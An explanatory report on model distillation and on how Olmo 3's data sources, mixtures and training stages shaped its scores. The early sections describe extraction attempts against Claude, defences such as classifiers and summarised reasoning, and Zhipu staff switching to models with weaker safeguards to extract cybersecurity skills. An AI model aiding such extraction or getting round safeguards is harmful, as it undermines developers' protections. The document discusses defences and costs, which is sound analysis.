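Broad sanctions could also harm researchers who have copied nothing without permission. The Allen Institute for AI used open Chinese models to write much of the post-training data for Olmo 3. Just Security acknowledges that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American companies with products built on such models, and that cloud providers would have to screen more of their customers. A rule against fake accounts and stolen credentials would avoid most of this harm, unlike a general ban on training with another model's answers, which could also prevent academics from studying how traits pass between models.

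### Defences and their cost to ordinary users

Anthropic looks for many accounts that send similar requests about the same narrow skill, and uses classifiers to recognise attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident of abuse. A user whose account shows warning signs, such as access from an unsupported country, may have to prove their identity.

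Even an accurate detector can flag many honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so almost a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. Researchers who send thousands of similar prompts to test a model would be especially likely to be flagged.

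NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful for training. If the suspicion is wrong, this could do more harm than a ban, because the customer may never find out that the answers are slightly worse, whereas a banned customer can appeal.

Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes copied transcripts less useful but also makes it harder for customers to see where an answer went wrong. Anthropic has also stopped new customers of its programming interface from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning. This blocks a common extraction technique but could inconvenience programmers who edit long conversations for legitimate reasons.

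Protecting one model well may shift the copying to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu employees gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Companies could respond faster by sharing details of suspicious accounts, but in April they were still limiting what they shared because they were unsure what American competition law allowed.

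## How the sources combine: one open model traced from start to finish

Olmo 3's data are public, so readers can trace each source through to the finished model. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million.

Pretraining Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate, a tenth of the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most Claude models of 2026 took less than a hundred times as much computation as Olmo 3. The team compared Olmo 3 only with open models. The best version of Olmo 3 scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, about the same as DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The closed models of 2026 are much stronger, especially as agents. *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3 on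 SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and the model fixed 0.6% of them.

### The pretraining pool and mixture

After cleaning, the team had 9.31 trillion tokens and drew a mixture of 5.93 trillion from them. Training of the 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens.

| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |
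| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 |

The average for web pages covers large differences. The team sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, then repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In one example, it discarded the bottom 40% of a topic and used the top 5% seven times.

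### Choosing the weights with small trial runs

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe how the team chose these proportions:

1. They train many small models, each on a different random mixture. For Olmo 3, these had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens.
2. For each test, they fit an equation that predicts the result from the share of each source.
3. They search for the mixture with the best predicted average.

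Models this small can only guess the answers to most exam and programming questions. The team therefore measures how much probability they assign to the correct answer, which rises long before they can produce it.

The search also limits repetition. If source j has Nⱼ tokens, training uses R tokens in total and k is the most passes allowed, its share pⱼ must satisfy:

pⱼ × R ≤ k × Nⱼ

The 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages could be repeated for at most seven passes, so they could make up no more than 4% of the Olmo 3 mixture. Their final share was 2.6%.

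The number of trial runs grows in proportion to the number of sources, and the sources keep changing while a model is in development. Chen and colleagues therefore freeze the proportions within a finished mixture and treat it as one source. When the PDFs arrived late, for example, the team could add them without working out the balance of web topics again. In a test with five such changes, this method needed 74% fewer trial runs than recalculating the whole mixture each time and kept 95% of the benefit. A billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture did 11.6% better than one trained on the sources in their natural proportions.

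For Olmo 3, the search strongly favoured web pages on science, mathematics and software. In a billion-parameter test model, scores fell slightly on 13 of 54 tests and held steady or improved on the rest. The mixture depends on which tests the developer picks, so a search aimed at programming produces a different mixture from one aimed at general questions. Ettinger and colleagues attribute a slight drop in general knowledge compared with Olmo 2 to their emphasis on science and mathematics.

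### When trial runs mislead

A trial model can be too small to rank data mixtures reliably. Chen and colleagues ranked mixtures using trial models of several sizes and compared the results with rankings from billion-parameter models. The correlation was above 0.89 for trial models with at least 15 million parameters but only 0.73 for those with 1 million, a size that an earlier method had recommended. They did not check the rankings against any model as large as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which has about a thousand times as many parameters as its trial models.

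The learning rate can also reverse a ranking, as Wang and colleagues found with two versions of the same web data. They explain this with a single training step at learning rate η:

change in test loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²c

Here a measures how well the training data points the model towards the test data, and c measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and c = 10, and dataset B has a = 0.9 and c = 6. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0087, but at η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06. When the learning rate is very low, the overshoot term is negligible, so the ranking depends only on a.

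A data mixture that works well in one stage may not help in the next. The topic weights that improved pretraining did not help in mid-training, so the Olmo team went back to the natural proportions for that stage.

### Mid-training

The mid-training mixture holds 100 billion tokens, so each figure below is also a percentage:

| Material | Billions of tokens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 | Selected pages |
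| Mathematics | 19.2 | Generated, partly by Qwen3 from web pages |
| Questions and answers | 13.9 | Generated, partly by GPT-4o mini from Reddit and Qwen2.5 32B from Wikipedia |
| Code | 10.0 | Public repositories |
| Python code | 10.0 | Public code that a model rewrote |
| Written reasoning | 8.3 | GPT-4.1, o4-mini, QwQ, Gemini and others |
| Instructions with answers | 6.1 | Two earlier collections |
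| Academic PDFs | 5.0 | Selected documents |

To see what the parts contribute, Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on two lopsided mixtures of the same size:

| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | Science, multiple choice | Other subjects, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning data | 27.5 | 11.9 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| No question-answer or instruction data | 60.8 | 35.6 | 62.5 | 69.6 |
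| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 66.4 | 77.4 |

Leaving out mathematics, code and reasoning data lowered the mathematics score by 30 points and barely improved scores elsewhere. In another test, the team removed the written reasoning and instructions from an earlier mixture while keeping its total size the same. Scores fell in every group of tests, with mathematics dropping from 48.7 to 43.1.

Small differences in score may be due to chance. Two mid-training runs of the 32-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics. The team averaged the parameters of the two resulting models, and the merged model scored 69.7.

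Removing leaked test questions from the training data lowered scores on some benchmarks, but not on GSM8K. The team found all of the GSM8K test questions in its data, yet the model trained without them did better, perhaps because the leaked copies had a different format.

A short stage then trained the model to handle texts of up to 65,536 tokens. It used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger one. About a third of these tokens came from long PDFs, and an older Olmo model added exercises to some of them, such as counting how often a word appears. The rest repeated the mid-training mixture.

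### Who wrote and judged the post-training data

| Set for Olmo 3 Think | Size | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (7B version) | 2.27 million examples | Mostly QwQ-32B; DeepSeek R1 for chat and safety | Programs, including tests written by GPT-4.1 |
| Preferences | 200,000 pairs | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | Nobody; the team assumed the larger model was better |
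| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | The model itself | Programs; Qwen3 32B for chat |

Mathematics makes up 38% of the fine-tuning examples and code 30%. Many of the examples are different answers to the same prompt. The reinforcement-learning prompts are split more evenly, with about 30,000 each for mathematics and following exact instructions, 23,000 for code and 21,000 for chat.

People mainly supplied questions. Users wrote the requests in WildChat, and experts wrote the college exam questions and answers behind 7,129 of the reinforcement-learning prompts. The team designed the filters and verifiers and tried out candidate models by hand. It also corrected for users' tastes by limiting each role-play character to ten appearances, because one character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in a draft set of 57,819 chat examples.

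To isolate the effect of each fine-tuning source, Ettinger and colleagues added them one at a time to 100,000 reasoning examples and trained an older Olmo model on the result. Prompts from WildChat and a similar collection raised the model's chat score from 19.0 to 38.5. Examples of following exact instructions raised the score for that skill from 35.7 to 70.4. They also raised the MMLU score from 52.4 to 64.1, although they don't teach academic subjects, probably because the model became better at answering in the required form. Each addition also meant more training, which may account for part of the gain.

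### Scores after each stage

The base model with 32 billion parameters developed as follows:

| After | Mathematics | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 71.7 |
| Mid-training | 69.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 |
| Long documents | 61.4 | 39.7 | 76.2 |

The team tested the finished Think model differently, letting it reason before answering, so the next table does not continue the first:

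| Test | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
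| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Preference training produced most of the improvement in programming, and reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in following instructions. Using both methods worked better than using either alone. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 on ten tests. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average to 71.9, preference training alone raised it to 72.7, and using one after the other raised it to 74.1.

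Mixing subjects in reinforcement learning also helps prevent gains in one skill from weakening another. When the team used only instruction-following prompts, the model followed instructions better but gave worse chat answers. The full mixture avoided this loss.

### A newer model that reuses the data

Meta's MobileLLM-R2, from November 2026, has 2.5 billion parameters and was pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Zhao and colleagues list its sources and their proportions. About 72% of the pretraining mixture comes from Olmo 3's collection, and another 16% is text that Llama 3 8B generated to link subjects, such as explanations of code in plain language. The first round of fine-tuning uses all the examples for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think.

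MobileLLM-R2 fixed 30.9% of the faults in SWE-Bench Verified, but scored 56.5% on MMLU, compared with 63.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Most of its ability to repair software came from training on examples of agents at work. The same base model fixed none of the faults after fine-tuning on long reasoning alone, and 27.0% after fine-tuning that also included agent examples. The low number of pretraining tokens makes the recipe look more efficient than it is, because a 30-billion-parameter Meta model served as teacher throughout pretraining and mid-training.

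### Whether post-training adds ability

Much of the debate over the claim that post-training only brings out existing abilities turns on what happens when a model gets many attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 2% to 60%. The base model would already have solved it within 128 attempts about 92% of the time, so the improvement need not be a new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that the advantage of models trained with reinforcement learning shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Other researchers found real gains on artificial tasks that the base model could not do.

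Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reconcile the two findings. They trained models with 100 million parameters only on invented arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

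On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved the model's first attempt but not pass@128. Training on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on problems beyond the pretraining range. Training on much harder problems did not bring such gains, presumably because the model almost never solved them.

In this setting, reinforcement learning could combine steps from pretraining in new ways, but it could not supply missing ones. The team set the same arithmetic in a second kind of story, and reinforcement learning failed there if the model had seen little or none of that kind in pretraining. But when simple two-step examples of it made up 1% of the pretraining data, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 steps. The same limit on reinforcement learning is hard to find in large models because they have seen so much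 text.

Reinforcement learning can look more powerful than it is when test questions leak into the training data. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which meaningless rewards improved scores as much as correct ones, because the mid-training data had included the test questions. Reinforcement learning must then have drawn out what the model already knew.

Zhao and colleagues gave five checkpoints of MobileLLM-R2 identical fine-tuning and conclude that it does not readily make up for weak earlier training. Their results are more mixed than that:

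| Starting point | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of pretraining | 22.4 | 85.4 | 29.6 |
| All of pretraining | 31.6 | 87.6 | 36.5 |
| All of mid-training | 45.0 | 90.2 | 49.8 |

Fine-tuning almost closed the gap on MATH-500, though scores there were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference. A 20-point gap remained on the harder AIME. Knowledge was harder to restore. The second half of mid-training concentrated on mathematics and code and lowered MMLU from 61.0 to 54.4. After the same fine-tuning, the model from the end of mid-training scored 35.7 on hard science questions, compared with 41.5 for the model from halfway through.

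Fine-tuning and preference training can give a model new skills because other models write the examples. In Olmo 3, preference training increased the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, so it did more than make existing solutions more reliable. The claim that training only makes existing solutions more reliable fits reinforcement learning better, because there the model learns only from its own attempts.

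Mid-training and post-training also overlap in the data they use. Written reasoning and instructions, the usual material of post-training, made up 14% of Olmo 3's mid-training tokens. Some of the ability a base model seems to have before post-training therefore comes from the kind of data post-training uses.
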